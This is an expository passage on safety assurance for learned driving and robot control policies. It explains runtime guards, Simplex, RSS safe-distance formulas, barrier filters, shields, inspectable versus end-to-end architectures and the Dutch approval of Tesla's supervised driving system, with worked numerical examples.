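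Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved, in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, that a car on a highway avoids collisions on a trip of any length, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. The proof covers simple traffic, with a single lane and cars ahead and behind. To write the proof, they had to define the car's motion and the safety condition precisely, which revealed that the written specification did not match the simulator supplied for RL. After trying to repair the mismatch, they still found many counterexamples that pointed to faults in the simulator. An assessor reading only the specification might have assumed that the policy had trained under the conditions described there.

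Proofs for complete driving systems are much rarer. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey systems trained mostly by imitation and sometimes with RL. They find that the public evidence for these systems' safety is mainly benchmark results, not safety certificates. They consider reachability analysis difficult to scale to policies that work from sensor images among many road users. The survey leaves out commercial systems whose makers publish too little detail, so some companies may have unpublished proofs.

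An assessor could reasonably ask for proof that the following car's policy is safe, since the policy has only three inputs. The maker would have to state the range of speeds, how hard the lead car may brake and how long the real brakes take to respond. The maker could allow for small measurement errors by widening the range of each input. If the sensor can miss the lead car altogether, no reasonable widening is enough, and the maker needs separate evidence of how often that happens.

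## Can a simple guard stand in for understanding the policy?

Proving that the small racing car stays clear of the walls took at least 40 hours of processor time per network, and an engineer would have to repeat the proof after every retraining. She can avoid this by putting a much simpler component, called a runtime guard, between the unproved network and the brakes. The guard checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a safety condition. For the car that follows another, the guard needs only a few lines of arithmetic, which an assessor can check by hand. The result stays valid whatever values the policy's 4,481 weights take.

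### A backup controller and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be a learned policy, normally runs the machine. A high-assurance controller can keep the machine safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance one might cause harm. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the high-assurance controller and the decision module in advance, so only the high-performance controller remains unverified.

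The backup doesn't have to do the whole job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between the primary controller and the backup fundamental to Simplex. The following car's backup could be a single instruction to brake at 4 m/s². In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. The primary controller in that system can be a human pilot, who cannot be verified either.

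In the traditional design, the backup never hands back control once it has taken over. That would be impractical for a car, which would have to finish its trip on the backup after one close call. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a switch back to the neural network and retrained the network while the machine was running. They tried this on a ground rover in a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

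Engineers disagree about how much of the guard they need to verify beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the backup, so the backup can be a neural network too. The part that does the checking then needs the proof instead. In a case study on groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

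### The distance at which the guard takes over

A decision module for the following car has to switch while braking can still prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a formula for the last safe moment. The three worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The smallest safe gap is

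d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v and u are the speeds of the following car and the lead car, ρ is the reaction time, a is the hardest the following car might accelerate before it reacts, b is the braking it can then guarantee, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the lead car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². In half a second, the following car covers 10 m at its present speed, plus another 0.25 m if it accelerates at a. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 55.1 m to stop, while the lead car needs 25 m. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

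When the gap falls below this value, the following car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during the reaction time. After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and doesn't reverse. The proof holds for a drive of any length and doesn't use the policy's weights. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, to repeat the proof for driving in a lane, and turns the result into Python code that keeps the guarantee.

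When several cars are nearby, the guard calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest. This works because RSS gives the car in front no duty to speed up for the one behind. If RSS imposed that duty, a car between a tailgater and a braking lead car would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Overruling the policy at 38 metres

Suppose another car moves into the lane 38 m ahead, and both cars are doing 20 m/s. If the policy behaves like the linear copy that aims for a time gap of 1.5 seconds plus 5 m, its target gap at this speed is 35 m, so it proposes to accelerate at 0.3 m/s². The guard calculates that the gap is 2.4 m too short. If the lead car made an emergency stop now, the cars would collide at about 16 km/h under the formula's worst-case assumptions.

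The guard allows the mild acceleration for half a second, then replaces it with braking at 4 m/s². After 0.2 seconds of braking, the car has slowed to just under 19.4 m/s and needs only 36.7 m at that speed, so control returns to the policy. The policy's target is still 35 m, so it accelerates again, and the guard soon brakes again. Passengers would feel brief, sharp braking roughly once a second.

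The ride is safe under the stated assumptions, but few people would buy the car. To fix this, the developer has to find out what gap the policy targets and retrain it to target a longer one.

The guard also needs its own access to the brakes. The policy may brake at no more than 3 m/s², and a guard with the same limit would need a gap of 58.8 m.

### Filters that pick the nearest permitted action

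A guard can also tighten its limits gradually. For this, an engineer chooses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside. The guard permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ κ h(current state)

with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0.9, the car may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step, so the margin can shrink towards zero but never fall below it. Among the permitted actions, the guard picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal:

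minimise (a − a_policy)², subject to the barrier condition

Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach for real-time controllers, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Finding the nearest action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. With only one action to choose, the solution is the smaller of two numbers.

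For example, the engineer might want the following car to keep a time gap of at least 1.5 seconds, so that h = g − 1.5v, with g for the gap. At ten steps a second and κ = 0.9, the barrier condition becomes

a ≤ (h + u − v) / 1.5

Suppose a retrained policy has learned to tailgate and keeps proposing 0.5 m/s² while both cars travel at 20 m/s.

| Gap | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the car does |
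|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 3 m | 2.0 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 30.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | Holds its speed |

The car brakes gradually until it is no longer closing in on the lead car. But if the lead car is doing only 10 m/s and the gap is 32 m, the formula requires braking at 5.3 m/s². The car's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s², so no permitted action exists. The RSS distance accounts for how long the car takes to slow down, but the barrier the engineer chose does not.

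In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety conditions and the limits of brakes or motors. For machines whose motion follows linear equations, they derive tests that show in advance where the filter will always have an action to choose. An assessor should ask for such a test, because a filter with no action to choose fails when it is needed to keep the car safe.

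### Shields computed in advance

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, an engineer can work out beforehand which ones are safe in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call a guard built this way a shield. They write the safety rules in a formal logic and make a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do. From the rules and the model, a program sets up a game between the machine and its surroundings. It then finds every state from which the machine can always avoid breaking the rules, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits any action that is certain to lead to another such state.

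Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay as it is for three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because 6 litres may flow in, and none out, before the valve can close again. The whole game has 602 states.

The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the rules and the coarse model, not on the size of the policy. The same shield would work for a network with a billion weights. But the shield's guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even though the shield had worked as designed.

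A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a policy that has already been trained. If it is used during training, the developer has to decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. If the policy gets the reward for the safe replacement, it loses nothing by proposing unsafe actions, and the highest-scoring policy may propose many of them. The following car's policy could learn to propose full acceleration all the time and rely on the shield to keep a safe distance. The developer can subtract points for unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that some may remain in the final policy. With either scoring method, the shield has to stay on after training.

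### Policies that trained behind a guard

Recent experiments show how much a policy can come to depend on its guard. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a driving policy cloned from a conventional controller and improved it with RL in a simulator, while a barrier filter corrected unsafe actions. They then tested the resulting policies on the same simulated roads with the filter switched off. A trip counted as safe only if the car arrived without colliding, leaving the road or committing any other safety violation.

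| Policy | Safe trips, filter off | Correction rate, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned, before RL | 70% | 3.33% |
| RL guided only by estimated return | 42% | 37.11% |
| Another RL method (Gaussian-DSAC) | 96% | 2.68% |
| Full method of Li and colleagues | 100% | 0.72% |

RL made the policy in the second row worse than the one it started from, and the filter had to correct more than a third of its actions. In the full method, the policy also learns from the corrections and tries to avoid situations that will need more of them. When the full method was run without learning from the corrections, the policy drove safely in 86 per cent of trips and had a correction rate of 5 per cent.

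The team repeated the work with a small unmanned vehicle, starting from 24 demonstrations by a human driver. With the filter off, the final policy succeeded in all 20 trials on each of the two courses it had trained on, and in 19 of 20 on a new course with a sharp bend. Twenty successes in 20 trials are weak evidence of safety because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The conventional controller that provided the corrections succeeded in 17 of 20 trials when it drove the new course by itself, which suggests that a guard can drive worse than the policy it supervises.

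The guard in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a table that an assessor can read. It has 16 rows, one for each combination of safe and unsafe distances to four neighbouring cars, and each row lists which of four actions the policy may choose. In ordinary two-lane traffic in the simulator CARLA, the guarded policy avoided collisions in every trip, compared with 8.6 per cent of trips for a plain RL policy. When neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the lane, the guarded policy avoided collisions in 92.9 per cent of two-lane trips and the plain policy in 5 per cent. With more lanes, the guarded policy had no collisions in ordinary traffic, but its collision rate rose to 13.4 per cent with the forced lane changes.

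These results come from an easy version of highway driving. The car never exceeded 10 m/s (36 km/h), and it got the exact positions of other cars from the simulator instead of measuring them with sensors.

If the cars ahead and behind are both too close, the table forbids slowing down, whereas RSS would require braking. If the next lane is also blocked, the table permits only holding the current speed, even though it classifies that situation as unsafe. An engineer may have good reasons for these entries, but an assessor can at least find them and object.

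### When the guard is another network

Guan and Li (2026) gave up this readability for a more capable guard in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. They left an existing driving planner unchanged and used PPO to train a second network that corrects the planner's path. Two more networks determine when this network intervenes. One estimates whether the planner will stay safe by itself, and the other estimates whether a correction can still bring the car back to a state the planner can handle.

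The test used 1,708 simulated scenarios from recorded city traffic. The original planner collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The guard's corrections fixed 117 of these failures but made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, which reduced the total to 140. Retraining the entire planner with RL fixed 111 but made 593 safe scenarios unsafe. In this test, the guard was the better way to repair the planner without causing many new failures.

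The guard was active for 1.2 per cent of the time in scenarios that were already safe and 39 per cent in the others. In one case, the car was slowing for a red light when a vehicle from the side pulled into its path. Without the guard, the planner braked harder and the car crashed. The guard made the car speed up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and pass in front, which a guard that can only brake would have forbidden. Removing either of the guard's first two short interventions caused a crash.

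Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe whenever recovery is possible, but the proof requires exact knowledge of which states are recoverable. The working system estimates this with two networks, and it failed to prevent 127 of the original 244 failures. To rely on it, an assessor would have to examine three new networks instead of one.

### Keeping a robot arm away from people

Factories have used simple guards around robots for a long time. One method lets a person and a robot arm share a space as long as the arm stops before the two can touch. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the calculation in 2016, and ISO moved this material into the second part of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The protective separation distance is

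S = w(T + t) + rT + D + C + Z

Here w is the person's speed towards the robot and r is the robot's speed towards the person. T is the time the system takes to react, t is the time the robot then takes to stop, and D is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react, and then takes 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is 1.6 m/s. The person then covers 0.8 m before the arm has stopped, and the arm covers 0.1 m before it starts to brake. With 0.2 m for C and 0.1 m for Z, the required distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4 m. Halving the arm's speed with the same braking reduces this to about 0.9 m, so the guard can let a slower arm work closer to people.

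The formula uses the arm's speed and how quickly it can stop, but not how it decides where to move, so it also works when an RL policy controls the arm. Most of the distance in this example comes from the person's movement. The warehouse robot whose scanner triggers at 1.5 m leaves this movement out. The robot stops in 1.2 m, so 1.5 m is enough if the person stands still. If she walks towards it, the same formula gives almost 3 m before any allowance for errors.

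### Why a walking robot cannot just switch off

All these guards rely on a safe state, which the machine can enter and stay in without endangering anyone. For a robot arm, this is usually standing still with the brakes on, and cutting the power gets it there. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so without power it falls. If a stiff rod as tall as a person (1.7 m) topples from upright, its top end hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot with limp joints would crumple instead, but it could still injure someone next to it. The separation distance would therefore have to cover anywhere the robot might fall.

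Boston Dynamics' programming interface for Spot offers two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts motor power at once, and the other first lets the robot settle on the ground. The second is gentler but works only if the software that controls the legs still works. If the fault lies in a learned walking policy, a guard that uses the same policy to sit the robot down depends on the component it is supposed to replace. A separate conventional controller could sit the robot down instead, but only if it can recover from whatever posture the policy has left the robot in, which may be impossible on a staircase.

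ISO is developing a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance, on legs or on wheels. Its first part, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft in 2025. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to justify their choice of safe state using general machinery standards and their own risk assessments.

### A learned policy inside Spot's controller

Boston Dynamics limited the role of RL in Spot in another way. The company explained in 2024 that the learned policy sets parameters for an existing model-based controller instead of commanding the motors directly. The controller predicts how the robot will move and calculates the forces its legs need. Developers train the policy in simulation to choose parameters that keep the robot from falling.

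This design keeps part of the system readable. Each parameter of the conventional controller has a name, a unit and a plausible range. If one sets step duration, an engineer can limit it to tested values, log it and investigate why it suddenly doubled. She can also rerun the conventional controller with the logged parameters to see whether a fall came from a bad choice by the policy or a bad prediction by the model. If the network output motor commands directly, she would have only its inputs and those commands to examine.

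She still can't tell from the log why the policy chose those parameters. Limiting each parameter separately does not guarantee balance, since two permitted values may be a bad combination. The conventional controller restricts what the policy can do, but unlike an RSS guard, it comes with no proof that the result is safe.

### What the guard does not know

A guard depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Given the paths that Uber's software predicted in the Tempe crash, an RSS guard would not have braked until late. It helps to give the guard its own sensor, such as a radar if the policy uses cameras, but someone then has to show that the two sensors do not fail in the same conditions.

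Small errors can also add up in a barrier filter, and Li and colleagues calculate by how much. If the car's real margin after each step is up to ε smaller than the condition requires, the margin can eventually fall to −ε/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.9, an error of 5 cm per step can leave the car half a metre inside the forbidden zone.

The RSS distance also depends heavily on its assumptions. Each row below changes one of them for the following car at 20 m/s.

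| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
| The lead car is really doing 18 m/s | 45.1 m |
| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The following car can guarantee only 3 m/s², for instance on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| The lead car may stop instantly, for instance by hitting something | 65.4 m |

The last value would be the safest choice, but traffic could hardly flow. Even with gaps of 40.4 m and cars 5 m long, a lane carries only about 1,600 cars an hour at this speed, while a busy motorway lane can carry around 2,000. Other drivers would also move into the gaps, triggering the guard each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine how much risk a society accepts in return for usable roads.

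Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has another limit, which its name reflects. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but the car can still be in one that others cause. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent surrounding cars from hitting it. If the guard brakes at 4 m/s² and a distracted driver hits the car from behind, the guard has worked as intended despite the crash.

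### What an assessor still has to ask about the policy

With a sound guard, an assessor can show that the car won't hit the one ahead without knowing why the policy called for acceleration at a gap of 38 m. She doesn't have to repeat that part of the assessment after retraining, because the guard's formula stays the same. An investigator can also trace every intervention to its actual cause, such as "braked because the gap was 38 m and the minimum was 40.4 m", an explanation the network alone could not have supplied.

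The guard covers only the hazards written into it. The distance rule, for instance, does not prevent the policy from braking for no reason on a clear road. For such hazards, the assessor has to examine the policy or ask for another guard. Waymo, Aurora and Torc all use additional layers to check their learned driving software, but every added rule can conflict with the others and leave the car with no permitted action.

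A guard can also hide faults in the policy, as the separate braking system did when the Motional robotaxi's planner ignored a cyclist. Crash counts would not have revealed that fault, so an assessor should ask for results with the guard switched off, in a simulator or on a closed track, as Li and colleagues reported them.

The intervention rate on the road is useful for the same reason. If the guard corrected the following car's old policy once every 1,000 km and corrects the new one 20 times over the same distance, the retraining has gone wrong, even if neither policy has caused a crash. The log records when each correction happened and which limit the policy had reached. The developer has to go back to the reward function and the simulator to find out why the new policy reaches that limit so often.

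## Must a self-driving system be built from inspectable parts?

A guard's log records when the policy reached a limit, but not how the policy interpreted the scene. If the car braked because it mistook a shadow for a truck, the developer would want the log to show that it had detected a truck. Some companies therefore divide driving into stages with readable intermediate outputs, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Others train a single end-to-end network and argue that hand-designed stages would limit its performance.

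Most public statements in this dispute come from companies selling one of the two designs. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* includes no figures from him for the comparison. It names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, and notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour a company with Waymo's head start.

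The term "end-to-end" causes some confusion. Drew Bagnell of Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, notes in *AI Transparency* (2024) that some authors call a system end-to-end if training can adjust all its parts together, even when it has separate modules. Waymo's system is also end-to-end in that sense. The companies disagree about whether a driving system should produce anything readable between sensor input and steering.

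### Waymo's objects and embeddings

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes an architecture in which one network combines camera, lidar and radar data and passes on two kinds of result. The first is an explicit description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The second is an embedding, a long list of numbers in which the network encodes useful information from the sensor data. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers.

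A second network, trained with Google's language model Gemini, handles scenes that call for general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is free, this network can suggest turning around. A third network uses the results of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

Waymo keeps the explicit results so that it can check paths while the car is driving, run simulations efficiently and give feedback during RL. The original models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones with a similar structure. An assessor therefore needs test results for the smaller models.

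### What Waymo uses RL for

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers showed why a company with plenty of recorded human driving would still want RL. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with RL and using a simple reward. In the hardest test scenarios, this policy had 38 per cent fewer safety events than one trained by imitation alone. Imitation already did well in easy scenarios, which are common in the recordings. The researchers ran these tests in simulation with a research policy.

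Waymo now uses RL in simulation to train the software that drives its cars. The simulator generates the traffic, and a learned model called the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo also uses the Critic to find poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and uses the Critic to check the fix in simulation.

A learned Critic makes the training record harder to interpret. An assessor could find the fault in the reward that encouraged tailgating by dividing 20 by 100, but she has no such numbers if a network supplies the score. She could give the Critic pairs of simulated trips that differ only in following distance and compare the scores, though she would learn which distances it scores higher only for the cases she tried.

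Any blind spot in the Critic would also affect several safeguards at once. If it failed to flag tailgating, it might reward tailgating in training, miss it on the road and approve a fix that didn't correct it. Waymo presents the Critic as protection against a driver that evaluates itself, but it builds both on the same underlying model. The company does have other sources of criticism, including its engineers and passenger complaints.

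### Who inspects the validator?

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* presented a separate onboard layer as the company's answer to the black-box problem. The layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and acts as a "hard backstop". But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it incorporates techniques such as RL.

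Waymo's objection to black boxes could therefore apply to its own validator. How serious this is depends on what the validator's learned part does, which Waymo has not explained. If fixed formulas reject every path that breaks a physical limit, and the learned part can only reject additional paths, an assessor can still rely on the formulas. At worst, the learned part could then make the car stop or swerve unnecessarily, which is itself a hazard on a motorway.

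The formulas provide less assurance if the learned part supplies their inputs. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, the RSS distance is 40.4 m if the lead car might brake at 8 m/s². If a network estimates that the lead car will brake at no more than 4 m/s², the same formula gives 15.4 m. Every step of the arithmetic is still checkable, but how close the car may get now depends on the network's estimate.

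An assessor should also ask where the validator gets its information about the road. In the December description, the network that generates the path also produces signals for validating it. If the perception network missed a pedestrian, both the path and the check might fail to account for her. A validator that processed the lidar data itself would be more independent. Waymo may have one, but describing the validator as "separate" does not establish that.

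### Aurora's ranked paths

Aurora's system chooses a path in two steps. According to Bagnell's *AI Alignment* (2024), a proposer first generates many possible paths, leaving out any that a truck could not physically drive. A ranker then scores them, and the truck begins to follow the one with the highest score. The system repeats this process many times a second.

Aurora learns the scores mainly from expert drivers, by a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method reverses ordinary RL: it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward R that would explain it. In the version Bagnell describes, the probability that an expert chooses a path is

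P(path) = e^R(path) / (sum of e^R over all proposed paths)

Suppose a truck is behind a slow car, and the ranker gives 2 points for staying there, 1 for changing lanes and 0 for braking. The formula predicts that experts would stay in 67 per cent of such cases, change lanes in 24 per cent and brake in 9 per cent. If the recordings show that most experts changed lanes, training raises the score for changing lanes. People label simulated examples of situations too rare to appear in the recordings.

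Aurora writes some rules into the ranker instead of leaving them to be learned. These rules, called invariants, are conditions that every chosen path must satisfy, such as staying on the roadway. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives stopping at red lights as another example. Chris Urmson, Aurora's co-founder, sees no reason to hope that a network will learn the Texas traffic code from human drivers, who often roll through stop signs. He expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to end up adding code to fix one fault after another.

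An invariant is readable, but it works only if the system has a reliable internal quantity for "roadway" or "red light". Bagnell argues from this requirement for readable stages. Suppose a truck fails to move off at a green light. If the stages are readable, an engineer can check whether the truck detected the light, whether it got the colour right and whether it expected another driver to run a red light. If all of that was correct, the fault lies in the decision. Without readable stages, she can only collect more examples, retrain the network and hope that this fixes the fault.

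Bagnell also claims that readable stages need exponentially less test data, because testers can check the traffic-light model without trying every combination of surrounding vehicles. If five features of a scene each have ten variants, there are 100,000 combinations but only 50 individual variants. The saving is smaller where features interact, such as when a bus hides the light. It also assumes that the later stages receive no information about the scene except the tested outputs.

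### Torc's "glass box"

Torc, a truck developer owned by Daimler Truck, trains its perception, prediction and planning modules together and adds rule-based guardrails. It calls the result a "glass box" because engineers can examine the output of each module. They can also change one module, test its output and then test the whole system. Torc does not mention RL in its description of the system.

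When the modules are trained together, repairing one can change how the whole system behaves. Suppose the perception module always places the vehicle ahead half a metre too close. The planner may have learned to allow for this. If an engineer then corrects the error, the perception module becomes more accurate, but the truck follows half a metre closer than before. Torc's final test of the whole system is therefore essential, even after a small repair to one module.

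### The case for one network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, defended the end-to-end approach in October 2025. He argued that nobody can write down all the trade-offs in driving, such as whether to go through a large puddle or briefly use the empty oncoming lane. He also considered the boundary between perception and planning badly defined. For example, a car should treat birds that are about to cross the road differently from birds that are settling down on it, but an object list might contain only the word "bird" for both.

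The argument about lost information is strong, and Waymo in effect accepts it by passing embeddings along with its objects. Elluswamy added that an end-to-end network can still produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and that Tesla tests its software in a learned simulator. Tesla has not published how much RL contributes to the policy in its cars.

Wayve, a London company, began with a simple form of RL. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), its researchers taught a real car to follow a lane using images from one camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. The system had no list of objects to inspect. But following a lane is a small part of driving, and this kind of reward depends on a person intervening before every crash.

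Raquel Urtasun, who heads the truck developer Waabi, wrote in 2024 that the company's single end-to-end system could generalise to any situation on the road, including those it had never encountered, according to FreightWaves' *Dueling approaches to AI in autonomous trucking*. Her evidence for safety came from the company's simulator, Waabi World, which cannot confirm that claim for situations it never generates.

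None of these companies has published a comparison in which only the architecture differs, so Waymo's low crash rates do not show that an end-to-end network with the same sensors would have done worse.

### How information gets past the object list

A readable output helps with assurance only if the planner depends on it or a separate check uses it. Otherwise it is a by-product, like the message from a program that prints "slowing for the car ahead" whenever the car brakes.

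Two research systems that Urtasun worked on before founding Waabi show the difference. Both learned from human driving, without RL. In *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019), one branch of a network detected other road users and a second branch scored each position the car might move to. The branches shared their earlier layers, but the scores did not depend on the detections. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) built the predicted positions of road users into the scores, so that the planner would avoid what the system displayed.

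Suppose the following car gets a camera. A perception network turns each image into a short list, "car ahead, 30 m, 18 m/s", and an embedding of 256 numbers. The planner receives both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let its output be a weighted average:

a = w × a_list + (1 − w) × a_emb

Here a_list is the acceleration that the list alone would produce, and a_emb is the acceleration that the embedding alone would produce. At 20 m/s, both are −1.3 m/s², so the car brakes at 1.3 m/s² whatever the value of w. Someone watching the display and the brakes will find that they always agree.

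To find out what the planner relies on, the engineer has to change what passes between the two networks. In one test, she changes the gap in the list to 60 m and keeps the embedding the same. If the planner used only the list, the linear formula that approximates the policy would give +1.7 m/s². In another test, she keeps the list the same and substitutes the embedding from an image of an empty road, for which a_emb is +1.0 m/s².

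| Planner | No change | List altered to 60 m | Embedding from an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the list (w = 1) | −1.3 m/s² | +1.7 m/s² | −1.3 m/s² |
| Uses mainly the embedding (w = 0.1) | −1.3 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² | +0.8 m/s² |

In the bottom-right cell, the car accelerates towards a vehicle that its object list correctly shows 30 m ahead. An assessor could have tested the list for a year without finding out that the car could do this.

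A real planner is not a weighted average, so the engineer would have to repeat the tests in many scenes. A list that contradicts its embedding may never have occurred in training, as with the altered video game images that Atrey and colleagues criticised, so the planner's response may be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal driving. She can supplement the tests with real disagreements from the operating record. If the list once left out a cyclist and the car slowed for him anyway, the planner must have got the information some other way.

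In that case, the bypass would have protected the cyclist. Removing the embedding would make the list a better explanation of the driving, but it could also make the car less safe. A developer who wants to keep both the list and the embedding can give the list to a separate guard. With a gap of 30 m at these speeds, an RSS guard would brake regardless of what the embedding made the planner do. However, it would not brake for the car ahead if the list omitted that car.

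Not every part of a self-driving system therefore has to be inspectable. But for each readable output, the maker should be able to name the component that uses it and show what happens when an engineer alters that output. The choice between explicit states and embeddings, which Bagnell calls an important implementation detail, matters more than that to an assessor because it determines whether tests of the readable outputs are evidence about the driving.

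### What the Dutch authority examined

Tesla's supervised system shows how regulators deal with a network whose maker favours the end-to-end approach. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In November 2026, Tesla changed the system's name in Europe from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026 under an EU procedure for technology that existing rules do not fully cover. The maker must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads and used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. It compared cars with the system to recent Teslas without it, checked how Tesla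 had collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics. Electrek (2026) adds that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

RDW's stated argument for safety rests largely on the driver. Its explanation does not mention the network's internals or how Tesla trained it, though RDW may have seen more than it can publish, since manufacturers give it confidential material. In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe", for the same reason. No one has to understand the policy to accept this argument, but the driver must have enough time to notice and correct a mistake.

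By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands, "without any relevant incidents" according to RDW. If that means no deaths, the mileage formula rules out only death rates above 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the rate for American drivers in 2013. The record also reflects the combined safety of the system and its drivers.

Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* reports that the Dutch regulator RDW receives data from Tesla every month instead of once a year, and that Tesla has to check any update with RDW in advance.

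### The vote in Brussels

Eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval by early December 2026. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that, according to a letter from the European Commission, everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary first.

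The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, opposes the approval. It complains that RDW has not published its test criteria or results and that the EU committee meets in private, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). ETSC wants EU-wide exemptions to depend on public evidence and independent experts.

A test in Brussels shows how more data could help explain a car's behaviour. In July 2026, the Belgian group Johanna.be tried the system in zones with a limit of 30 km/h. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, with an average speed of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. At the time, drivers could let the car exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent, which would allow 45 km/h in these zones. Tesla cut the maximum margin to 10 per cent in November. The speeding could have come from the driver's setting, from a misread sign or from behaviour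 the network had learned from human drivers. A log of the setting, the detected limit and the planned speed would help to distinguish these causes.

### What American investigators asked for

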